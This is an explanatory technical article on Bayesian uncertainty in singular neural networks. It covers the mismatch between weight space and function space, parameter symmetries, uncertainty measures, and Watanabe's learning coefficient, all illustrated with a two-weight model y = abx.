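# Function-space and parameter-space Bayesian uncertainty for singular neural networks

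## Weights, functions and what makes a neural network singular

A neural network computes an output f(x, w) from an input x and a list of adjustable numbers w, called its weights. Ordinary training looks for one setting of w that fits the data, and the network uses that setting for every prediction. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over w and updates it as data come in, so its predictions include a measure of the uncertainty that remains.

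People who use a neural network mostly care about the function it computes, and many weight settings, including very different ones, can compute the same function. The posterior distribution over weights can therefore stay wide even after the data have determined the function almost exactly. Statisticians distinguish weight space, the set of all weight settings, from function space, the set of input-output functions, and much of the difficulty in Bayesian deep learning comes from the mismatch between the two.

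### Bayesian inference over weights

Inference starts from a prior p(w), a distribution that states which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The usual choice gives every weight an independent normal distribution centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the observed data D. In a regression problem, where the data are the network's output plus normal noise of variance 1, the log of the likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of squared errors, so a high likelihood simply means a close fit. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

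p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is an integral over all possible weights, so it does not depend on w. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size.

To forecast the outcome y′ at a new input x′, one averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw

The predictive distribution's spread comes partly from noise in the data, which would remain even if the right function were known. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the model and appears here as disagreement between the functions that the posterior allows. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) reduces Bayesian prediction to specifying a prior, computing or sampling the posterior, and averaging the predictions. The weights affect the average only through their predictions,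 so two settings that compute the same function contribute the same prediction.

Since the posterior has no usable formula, researchers often draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. In the simplest version, the sampler starts at some weight setting and proposes a small random change. It then computes the ratio of the posterior density at the new setting to the density at the old one, in which the unknown p(D) cancels. The sampler moves if the density is higher at the new setting, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio or stays where it is. Repeating this rule produces a random walk, called a chain, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. The average of the forecasts along the chain approximates the integral above. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that without the occasional move to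 lower density, the chain would collapse onto the peak of the posterior and miss the rest. The computation required typically grows quickly with the number of weights.

### A network with two weights

A very small network is enough to show the mismatch between weights and functions. It has one input, one hidden unit with no nonlinearity, and one output:

y = abx + noise

The weight a multiplies the input and the weight b multiplies the result. The noise is normal with variance 1, the average squared input is 1, and a and b have independent standard normal priors. The true product ab is 1, so the true function is y = x. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb et al., 2026) introduces the subject with a family of networks, and the simplest is this one with smaller noise.

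Weight space here is a plane with axes a and b. Function space is one-dimensional, because the network can only compute straight lines through the origin, and the slope ab determines which one. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (½, 2) all have slope 1. So does (−1, −1), since (a, b) and (−a, −b) always give the same slope. The settings that compute the true function are those with ab = 1. They form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

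With n = 100 observations, the log likelihood is −50(ab − s)² up to a constant, where s is the least-squares estimate of the slope, so it depends on the weights only through their product. As a function of the slope ab, the likelihood is a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1. The prior hardly shifts this curve, so the data determine the product to within about 0.1.

The data do not do this for a and b. Suppose the estimate s is exactly 1. Then (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼) have the same likelihood, and only the prior distinguishes them. The prior density at (1, 1) is about three times that at (2, ½) and about 1,100 times that at (4, ¼). On the positive branch, the middle 95% of the posterior for a runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.3. Over both branches, a has a standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with 1.0 under the prior. The standard deviation increases because a product near 1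 rules out settings where either weight is close to zero, and the prior had put much of its probability there.

Even with 10,000 observations, the standard deviation of a stays at about 1.2, while that of the product falls to 0.01. The posterior means of a and b are both zero because the two branches balance. A network with both weights set to these means computes the flat line y = 0, which the data exclude by a wide margin. The posterior predictive distribution avoids this problem because it averages forecasts rather than weights, and nearly all the forecasts come from lines with slopes close to 1.

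### Regular and singular models

The standard large-sample theory of statistics does not cover a model like this one. That theory rests on two conditions. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions for the data. If two settings give the same distribution, no amount of data can separate them. The other condition concerns the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the distribution of the data. Its entry in row i and column j is the average, over data that the model itself generates at w, of

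(∂ log p / ∂wᵢ) × (∂ log p / ∂wⱼ)

For regression with noise variance 1, the entries of the Fisher information matrix are the averages over inputs of (∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ). Regularity requires this matrix to be positive-definite, which means that moving the weights in any direction changes the distribution of the data to first order. Otherwise the matrix has a null direction, and *A Differentiable Covariance Calculus for Linear Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes movement along such a direction as invisible in the data.

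Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher matrix is positive-definite, and "strictly singular" otherwise. Most authors shorten this to singular. The two conditions are separate. For example, the model y = w³ + noise is identifiable, because no two values of w have the same cube, but its Fisher information, 9w⁴, is zero at w = 0.

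The two-weight network fails both conditions. It is not identifiable, as the hyperbola shows. For the Fisher matrix, the derivative of abx with respect to a is bx and the derivative with respect to b is ax, so with an average squared input of 1 the matrix is

[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for all weights. The null direction, (a, −b), is tangent to the hyperbola, and a small step along it stretches one weight and shrinks the other by the same proportion.

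One definition of singularity depends on the true distribution as well as the model. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, calls a case regular if a single parameter setting comes closest to the true distribution and the error curves upwards from it in every direction. As data accumulate, the posterior then shrinks around that point and approaches a normal distribution. A model with layers or hidden variables does not meet this condition. Its best settings typically form a curve or a surface, according to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*. A number called the learning coefficient then replaces half the parameter count in the large-sample formulas. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) counts networks of virtually any architecture as singular.

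*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) uses "singular" in an unrelated sense, for a probability distribution that has no density because all its mass lies on a set of zero volume. In what follows, "singular" always describes a model in the sense defined above.

### Why networks have so many equivalent weights

Networks with thousands or billions of weights have the same kind of redundancy as the two-weight model, in several forms at once. Take a network with one hidden layer of M units:

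f(x) = Σ vⱼ σ(uⱼ · x + cⱼ), summed over the units j = 1, …, M

Unit j multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights uⱼ, adds a constant cⱼ (its bias), applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation), and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight vⱼ.

Swapping two units together with all their weights only reorders the terms of the sum, so every setting of the weights has M! relabelled versions that compute the same function. If the activation is tanh, an S-shaped curve with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together also leaves the function unchanged, which gives a further factor of 2 for each unit. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, calculate that a single hidden layer of 128 tanh units has at least 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ settings for each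 function. These equivalent settings make the model non-identifiable, but they are generally isolated points, so by themselves they do not create directions in which the weights can move continuously without changing the function.

**Rescaling.** The most common activation in textbook networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor per hidden unit. Each factor can vary continuously, like the position along the hyperbola, and this makes the Fisher matrix degenerate. Murfet and colleagues prove that the matrix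 of a ReLU network is degenerate at every setting where at least one hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias. Their proof turns the rescaling into a linear relation between the derivatives of f, which the rows of the matrix must also satisfy. For the two-weight network the relation is a(∂f/∂a) − b(∂f/∂b) = 0, which holds because both terms equal abx. Murfet and colleagues add that ReLU networks are much more degenerate than rescaling alone would make them.

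Layers with no activation between them have still more freedom. If a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves their product unchanged. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) gives this as a case where the data distribution determines functions of the product but not the entries of the two matrices. Transformers have the same freedom because attention depends on its query and key matrices only through their product (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). With keys of dimension 64, this alone gives 64² = 4,096 free directions for each attention head.

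**Surplus units.** A network may have more units than its function needs. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Sussmann showed in 1992 that non-identifiability can arise in this way in networks with S-shaped activations, and gave conditions under which a network with no surplus units is unique. Zhao and colleagues report a result by Şimşek and co-workers that in a tanh network of minimal size, the weight settings that differ only by permuting units are separate, but one extra unit per layer joins them all into a single connected set. This is possible because the extra unit, while its outgoing weight is zero, can copy the incoming weights of a working unit and then gradually take over its outgoing weight. The old unit is then free to do the same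 for the next.

This list is not complete. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of two ReLU networks that compute the same function with different numbers of hidden layers, which rescaling or reordering within a layer cannot explain. Zhao and colleagues mention a simpler case, in which a single unit ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but rescaling cannot turn one pair into the other.

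The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function, so it has all these symmetries, but the posterior keeps only those that the prior shares. An independent normal prior with equal variances does not change when units swap places or signs flip, so every such version of a setting has exactly the same posterior density. Rescaling does change the prior density. As Kobialka and colleagues explain, the normal prior favours balance between the two layers, so the posterior of the two-weight model is highest near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and falls away along each branch, forming a pair of curved ridges in the shape of a butterfly. Larger networks have more of these equally high peaks, and Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, list them among the reasons why chains get trapped and fail to converge.

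## Deciding whether the question concerns weights or predictions

A chain trapped on one branch of the hyperbola ab = 1 describes a and b poorly but the slope ab well. That is enough for a forecaster, who needs only the slope, but not for an engineer who wants to average two trained networks or delete their least important weights, because those tasks use a and b themselves. The intended use is worth settling before choosing a sampler or an approximation, because it determines which quantities the computation has to get right.

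### Two routes to one posterior

Let T(w) be the function that a network computes with weights w. Drawing weights from the prior and keeping only T(w) gives a distribution over functions, called the induced prior. Doing the same with the posterior over weights gives the induced posterior. Applying Bayes' rule directly to functions, starting from the induced prior, also gives the induced posterior, provided that the likelihood depends on the weights only through the function.

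The proof is short. Write L(f) for the likelihood of a function f, and let A be any set of functions. The induced posterior probability of A is the posterior probability of all the weights whose function lies in A:

P(f ∈ A | D) = ∫_{T(w) ∈ A} L(T(w)) p(w) dw / ∫ L(T(w)) p(w) dw

Apart from the prior, w enters these integrals only through T(w). Each integral therefore adds up L over functions and gives each function the prior probability of the weights that compute it. The induced prior, Π, measures exactly that probability, so

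P(f ∈ A | D) = ∫_A L(f) dΠ(f) / ∫ L(f) dΠ(f)

This is Bayes' rule with Π as the prior, and it holds however many weight settings give the same function. The denominators also agree, so both calculations give the same p(D), which statisticians use to compare models. The function-space view therefore loses nothing about predictions. This requires Π to be the prior over functions induced by the prior over weights, and a different prior over functions would give a different posterior.

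In the two-weight model a function is just a slope, p = ab. The induced prior density of p comes from adding up the prior over all pairs (a, b) with that product:

(1/π) ∫₀^∞ exp(−(a² + p²/a²)/2) da/a = K₀(|p|)/π

Here K₀ is a modified Bessel function, which grows without limit as its argument approaches zero and falls off roughly exponentially when its argument is large. The normal priors on the two weights therefore give the slope a prior that is far from normal. The slope's prior has variance 1, like a standard normal, but puts 22% of its probability within 0.1 of zero, compared with 8% for a standard normal.

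With 100 observations and a least-squares slope of exactly 1, the posterior density of p is proportional to K₀(|p|) exp(−50(p − 1)²). Its mean is 0.986 and its standard deviation is 0.10. Sampling a and b from the weight posterior and multiplying them gives the same distribution but takes much more work.

The same approximation can have a larger error over weights than over functions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions that induce them. The two divergences are equal if each function has only one weight setting. Suppose an approximation to the two-weight posterior is perfect on the positive branch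 and misses the negative one entirely. Its divergence from the true posterior is log 2, about 0.69, over weights and practically zero over slopes.

The equivalence holds for whole distributions and averages over them, but not for their peaks. The posterior density over weights is highest at a = b = ±√0.99, which gives a slope of 0.99. The posterior density over slopes is highest at p = 0, where K₀ is infinite, even though the posterior probability that the slope lies within 0.1 of zero is below 10⁻¹⁶. If the "most likely function" means the one with the highest density, it is therefore a flat line, which the data rule out.

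Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) study this mismatch in general in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* They convert the log density of the weights into the log density of the function by subtracting half the log determinant of a matrix built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Wolpert had earlier derived a similar correction in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*. For regression with noise variance 1, the matrix equals the Fisher information matrix if both are computed over the same input distribution. In the two-weight model, the matrix's determinant is zero everywhere, so the correction is infinite at every setting of the weights. Qiu and colleagues find that with neural networks the correction admits trivial solutions of infinite density. They also show that the most likely function is not necessarily closer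 to the posterior average, which forecasts use, than ordinary trained weights are.

### Two measures of epistemic uncertainty

The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of f(x′, w) over the posterior, which is the part of a prediction's variance that does not come from noise. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, compares it with a weight-space measure, the trace of the posterior covariance matrix, which is the sum of the weights' variances.

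Rügamer's example is the deep linear model, which multiplies the input by a chain of weight matrices with no activation in between:

y = w_Lᵀ W_{L−1} ⋯ W₂ w₁ x + noise

With a single input x, the product of the weight matrices is one number, the slope. As data accumulate, the posterior for the slope concentrates at its true value β, and the variance of the prediction goes to zero. The trace of the weights' posterior covariance does not go to zero, because many sets of matrices have the product β. In the two-weight model, the smallest case, the two measures behave as follows when the least-squares slope is exactly 1 at each sample size.

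| Observations | Variance of the prediction at x = 1 | Trace of the weight covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 2.86 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.86 |

By the second measure, the model is more uncertain at the end than it was before any data were observed. Most of the remaining spread is between the two branches. Within one branch, the trace settles at 0.46.

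Rügamer gives the limit for the deep linear model as dτ², where d is the number of weights and τ² is the prior variance. This would be 2 in the two-weight case. That figure is an average over slopes drawn from the prior, and the limit for a particular slope can differ from it. The limit is 0.81 for a slope of 0.1, 2.86 for a slope of 1 and 4.9 for a slope of 2.

These limits follow from a general result about models whose parameters the data cannot fully determine. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, rewrites such a model, where possible, in terms of one quantity that determines the distribution of the data and another that does not affect it. In the two-weight model these can be the slope p and the weight a. As data accumulate, the posterior for the first quantity concentrates at its true value. The distribution of the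 second given the first stays the same as in the prior, because the likelihood does not involve the second. The large-sample posterior for a is therefore its prior distribution given that ab = 1. Gustafson finds that such limits are often narrower than one might expect, but in the two-weight model a ends up more spread out than under the prior if both branches of ab = 1 are included.

The same thing happens in a network with an activation. Rügamer generated data from a ReLU network with five inputs and five hidden units, fitted a Bayesian network of the same size, and varied the sample size between 64 and 16,384. Prediction error fell and levelled off as the data grew, while the trace stayed constant. Within a single ordering of the hidden units, the variance vanished, so all the leftover spread came from relabelling the units. (Spare units add a continuous spread, which the exact ReLU posterior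 describes.)

Uncertainty about the weights can remain with unlimited data, even if the model is well specified. The two-weight model contains the true function exactly, yet its weights remain uncertain. A common account of epistemic uncertainty overlooks this. For example, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) places inference uncertainty in "parameter or hypothesis space" and treats it as vanishing with unlimited data if the model is well specified. That is correct for functions but not for weights.

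### Whether the leftover spread is uncertainty

Statisticians were arguing about this long before Bayesian deep learning. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, trace one side to Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". With a proper prior, a posterior always exists and can be reported. In the longer passage, which opens Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts*, Lindley concedes that the data do not change the conditional distribution of the unidentified parameter.

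San Martín and González think that reporting a posterior over parameter values the data cannot distinguish invites a mistake. Their simplest example has three possible parameter values, two of which give every observation the same probability. Data can shift probability between that pair and the third value, but the ratio within the pair stays as the prior set it. A reader who sees a posterior probability for each value may think the data helped determine that ratio. San Martín and González would merge the pair and work with the smaller model. For neural networks, the same advice amounts to doing the inference over functions.

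Two further facts favour treating the leftover weight spread as an artefact of notation. First, the spread depends on the units of the weights. Rewriting the two-weight model in terms of a′ = 10a and b′ = b/10, and transforming the prior to match, leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the limiting trace from 2.86 to about 143. Second, the spread depends on the prior however much data there is. Doubling the prior standard deviation of a and b raises the limiting trace from 2.86 to 4.86.

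The best case for the other side comes from outside machine learning. San Martín and González also discuss a diagnostic test of unknown accuracy, with no perfect test to compare it to. The data determine only the proportion of people who test positive. A proportion of 20% fits a perfect test and a prevalence of 20% just as well as it fits a test that is right 90% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a prevalence of 12.5%. The prevalence is a fact about the population, so uncertainty about it is real even though more data of this kind cannot remove it.

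The answer depends on whether the parameter refers to anything beyond the model's predictions. Prevalence does, but the weight a in y = abx generally does not, because the world that generated the data has a true slope but no true value of a. The leftover spread in the weights is therefore mostly an artefact for anyone interested in the world. It matters in practice when a procedure treats a network's weights, or their variances, as meaningful. Rügamer similarly argues that working in function space largely removes the problem, but that the leftover spread can mislead procedures that depend on the parameters.

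### Uses that need only predictions

Forecast intervals come straight from the posterior predictive distribution. With 100 observations, the 95% interval for y at x = 2 in the two-weight model runs from about −0.03 to 3.97. The noise contributes variance 1, doubt about the slope contributes 0.04, and the trace of the weight covariance plays no part. (How often such intervals hold the truth, especially on unfamiliar inputs, is a separate matter.)

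Likewise, a system that abstains by handing a case to a person when it is too unsure should base that decision on the spread of its predictions for that case. The trace would be useless as a trigger because it is the same for every input. In the two-weight model, a trace threshold below 2.86 would also make the system abstain forever.

In active learning, the model chooses which examples people should label next. Rügamer tracked both measures over successive rounds of labelling, using a network with 40 hidden units, eight times as many as the true function needed. The weight-space measure hardly changed, while the function-space measure fell below a preset uncertainty threshold at round 5. A team waiting for the weight-space measure to fall would have kept paying for labels after that round.

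BALD, a popular active-learning score, is defined on the weights but takes the same value in function space. It scores a candidate input by the mutual information between its unknown label and the weights, which is how much the label is expected to reveal about them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) suggests that BALD is often best read as an approximate measure of the short-run reduction in parameter uncertainty. The label depends on the weights only through the function, so it carries the same information about both. For the two-weight model after 100 observations, a label at x = 1 is expected to provide about 0.005 nats of information about either. Because BALD measures an expected reduction, it excludes the part of the weight uncertainty that data cannot reduce, which the *level* of weight uncertainty includes.

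### Uses that read the weights

Networks are often merged by averaging their weights. The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have a slope of 1, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a slope of 1.56. Pruning also depends on which weights represent the function. Deleting the smallest weight at (4, ¼) removes b and leaves a flat line, while the same function at (1, 1) has no small weight to delete.

Continual learning is the case for which Rügamer supplies an experiment. A network that learns task A and then task B tends to lose its ability at A. Elastic Weight Consolidation, or EWC, guards against this by giving each weight an importance score after task A. During task B, it adds a penalty

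(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is its importance, usually its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, and λ sets the overall strength.

In the two-weight model, both importance scores are 1 at (1, 1). Moving to (2, ½) leaves the function unchanged but incurs a penalty of 0.625λ, while moving to (1, 1.5) raises the slope by half and incurs a penalty of only 0.125λ. This happens because the penalty treats each weight separately, so it does not account for changes in a and b that cancel.

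Rügamer compared two versions of EWC at λ = 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100, using a network with 20 hidden units where the true function needed five. Tasks A and B shared hidden features and the same kind of noise, and differed only in how the output layer combined the features. One version of EWC used ordinary diagonal Fisher scores. The other corrected these scores for groups of units that did the same job, removing the variance due to directions that leave the function unchanged.

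The uncorrected scores overstated the importance of each group by a factor of about seven. The corrected scores gave a lower root-mean-square error on task B at every value of λ, by about 0.125. This is good evidence that redundant units can distort importance scores by a large factor, but weaker evidence that the correction improves continual learning as a whole. Rügamer reports the error on task B, which any weakening of the penalty should reduce. EWC is meant to preserve task A, so the missing comparison is the error on A at equal error on B. The set-up was also small and synthetic, and Rügamer presents it as a targeted demonstration.

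Some interpretability work also needs weights, because it studies the neighbourhood of one trained network. An analyst may want to know which of the equivalent internal arrangements this network uses. The best of this work, however, measures something other than the individual weights.

### Quantities that the symmetries leave alone

A middle course between the full weight posterior and the predictions alone is to sample the weights but report only quantities that stay the same when the weights move along a symmetry. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* makes this precise. It treats two weight settings as equivalent if they give the same distribution for the data, and calls a quantity distribution-invariant if it takes the same value on all equivalent settings. These are exactly the quantities that can be computed from the predictive distribution alone, so their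 posterior averages depend only on the posterior induced on predictive distributions.

In the two-weight model, ab is invariant under weight changes that leave the predictions the same, but a/b is not. When a model multiplies two weight matrices, the singular values of their product are invariant. For a network, the average squared size of the output over the data is invariant.

A weaker requirement, that a quantity not change when units are rescaled or reordered, keeps some information about how the network is arranged. One such quantity, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, is the sorted list of each unit's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. Rescaling a unit doesn't change its product, and sorting removes the effect of swapping units. The list still describes individual units, which the function alone may not determine. It does change if one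 unit is split into two with the same incoming direction whose products sum to the original. Summing the products of units with the same direction removes this dependence too.

*The Loss Kernel* takes the middle course by drawing weight settings from a region of low loss around a trained network, recording the loss on each input at each draw, and computing how the losses on two inputs vary together. A high covariance suggests that the network uses the same internal mechanisms for both inputs. In a transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, covariances between addition and division problems clustered narrowly around zero, while covariances between problems of the same type were much larger.

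Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, apply a related method to a transformer with 15 million parameters that had learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells connect the bottom edge to the top. They sampled weights near the trained network and measured how its losses responded to changes in the density of occupied cells. The results suggested that the model would learn the connection rule more easily from sparser grids. When they retrained it on data biased towards sparse grids, it learned the rule faster. A method that samples weights can therefore make predictions that a new training run confirms, provided it measures losses.

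These methods still depend partly on the weights. Both keep their samples near the trained network with a Gaussian centred on its weights, and rescaling the weights changes the shape of the loss around that centre. In the two-weight model, if the loss alone would give the slope a standard deviation of 0.1 and the Gaussian alone would give each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, the sampled slopes have, to first order, a variance of 0.0067 around (1, 1) and 0.0094 around (4, ¼). Rescaling leaves the measured quantity unchanged but alters the sampling distribution, so the results differ by about 40% for the same function.

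### A short decision procedure

1. Write down the number or decision that the application needs. Then change the weights in ways that leave the function alone, by swapping hidden units and by rescaling them, and compute it again.
2. If the result stays the same, the question concerns predictions. Measure uncertainty by the spread of the outputs, and judge a sampler or an approximation by its outputs too. A chain that covers one branch may be good enough.
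3. If the result changes, look for an invariant replacement: a product in place of its factors, a score for a group of equivalent units in place of a score for each, or networks whose units have been matched up before averaging. Check that the sampling distribution does not bring the dependence back in.
4. If the application really does need particular weights, state the prior and the scale of the weights along with any uncertainty figure. Report the spread within one branch separately from the spread between branches, and do not plan on more data to remove either.

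## Working out the shape of a singular posterior

For regular models, large-sample theory describes the weight posterior as a normal distribution that narrows as data accumulate. This theory does not hold for neural networks, and Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to develop a replacement. His theory gives how fast the posterior concentrates around the weights that compute the true function, how strongly the marginal likelihood p(D) penalises a network's size, and how accurate the averaged predictions are.

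### Why the normal limit fails

In a regular model, only one weight setting, w₀, matches the true distribution. Near w₀, the log likelihood is approximately a downward-curving quadratic, so its exponential, the likelihood, is approximately a normal curve. This gives the posterior its normal limit, whose covariance is the inverse Fisher information matrix divided by the number of observations n.

The same approximation gives p(D). Statisticians usually work with its negative logarithm, the free energy:

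F = −log ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

Levine explains the size of F by volume. The posterior occupies a ball around w₀ with a radius of about 1/√n. With d weights, the prior probability of that ball is proportional to n^(−d/2), so its negative logarithm grows as (d/2) log n. The free energy is therefore the negative log likelihood of the best fit, plus a penalty of (d/2) log n, plus a remainder that stays bounded. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses this formula to compare models, so each extra weight adds (1/2) log n to the penalty.

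The argument fails for the two-weight model y = abx + noise. The determinant of its Fisher matrix is zero at every (a, b), and the normal approximation divides by the square root of that determinant, so it gives an infinite volume. A normal distribution also cannot follow the curved ridges of this posterior.

A posterior can also be far from normal at weights where the normal approximation should eventually hold. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, plotted the posterior for y = a tanh(bx) + noise. If the true a and b are both nonzero, only (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the true function, and the posterior should eventually be approximately normal around each. At 5,000 observations it still looked far from normal.

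### Counting the weights that fit almost perfectly

Watanabe's theory also uses volume, but it doesn't assume that the region being measured is a ball. Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model with weights w. It is zero where the model computes the true function. For regression with noise variance 1, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the model's function and the true one, so in the two-weight model with true slope p₀ it equals (ab − p₀)²/2.

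Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is at most ε. If K is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series near each point) and the prior is smooth and positive, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and the integer m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, the region where K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. A smaller λ means more weight settings fit almost perfectly.

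The table gives this prior probability for the two-weight model at two true slopes. The last column is for a regular model with two weights, y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, with uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1 and both true weights zero. A tolerance of δ means K ≤ δ²/2, which puts the slope within δ of the truth in the two-weight model and the point (a, b) within δ of the origin in the regular model.

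| Tolerance δ | Two-weight model, true slope 1 | Two-weight model, true slope 0 | Regular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 3.6% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 0.027% | 0.51% | 0.00005% |

When δ shrinks by a factor of 10, ε shrinks by a factor of 100. The probability then falls by a factor of 100 in the regular model, so λ = 1, and by a factor of 10 at true slope 1, so λ = ½. At true slope 0 it falls by a factor of 6 and then 7 in successive steps, and the factor approaches 10 only slowly because of the logarithm. Here λ is again ½, but m = 2. Levine finds the same pattern for a²b² on a square, where the near-optimal area is of order √ε log(1/ε).

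### Resolution of singularities

For most networks nobody can compute V(ε) directly. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 provides another way. It guarantees a change of variables w = g(u), in finitely many overlapping patches, that turns K and the prior into products of powers. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes the result as

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

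p(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|

Here |g′(u)| is the factor by which the change of variables stretches volume, b(u) is smooth and positive, and the exponents are non-negative integers. Each coordinate has a ratio (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), which counts as infinite if kⱼ = 0. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest ratio in any patch. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates within one patch that have this ratio.

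With one coordinate, the integral of u^h over the region where u^(2k) ≤ ε is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several coordinates, the smallest exponent dominates as ε shrinks, and each additional coordinate with that exponent adds a factor of log(1/ε). Many different changes of variables produce this form, but they all give the same λ and m.

At true slope 0, the two-weight model needs no change of variables, because K = a²b²/2 is already a product. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both ratios are ½, which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. The constant ½ in K doesn't affect λ or m.

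When the true slope is 1, let u₁ = ab − 1 and u₂ = a. Then K = u₁²/2, and the stretching factor is 1/|a|, which is finite and positive near the hyperbola ab = 1 because a cannot be zero there. The first coordinate has ratio ½. The second has an infinite ratio because K does not depend on position along the hyperbola. So λ = ½ and m = 1.

The regular model above takes more work because its K = (a² + b²)/2 is a sum of squares, not a product. The standard tool is the blow-up, which *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) develops into an algorithm for a family of polynomials. Setting a = u₁ and b = u₁u₂ turns K into u₁²(1 + u₂²)/2, with stretching factor |u₁|. Since 1 + u₂² is never zero, only u₁ counts, and its ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, as it should for a regular model.

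Watanabe works through a small neural network with three weights, for which K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one patch, substituting c = ab(bt − 1), where t is a new coordinate, gives K = a²b⁴(1 + t²) and a stretching factor of |ab²|. The ratio for a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the ratio for b is (2 + 1)/4 = ¾. No other patch has a smaller ratio, so λ = ¾, half of the 3/2 that a regular model with three weights would have.

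In the new coordinates the posterior also has a known shape. In each patch it approaches

exp(−n u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| b(u)

which Watanabe calls a standard form. The whole posterior is a mixture of these, one from each patch. At true slope 0 the mixture is a cross with arms along the two axes. At a given value of a, the arm has a width of about 1/(|a|√n) in the b direction, so the posterior density of a is roughly proportional to 1/|a| between 1/√n and 1. Every tenfold range of |a| between those limits holds about the same probability, and the number of such ranges grows with log n. A normal distribution has a single scale and cannot reproduce this.

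### Free energy and prediction error

The volume law leads to the large-sample formula for the free energy:

F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

Here Lₙ(w₀) is the average negative log likelihood at the best weights, and Rₙ is a random remainder whose distribution converges as n grows. Apart from sampling fluctuations, the marginal likelihood divided by the true likelihood is the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. Only weights with K below about 1/n contribute much to this integral, so it is roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this gives the two penalty terms.

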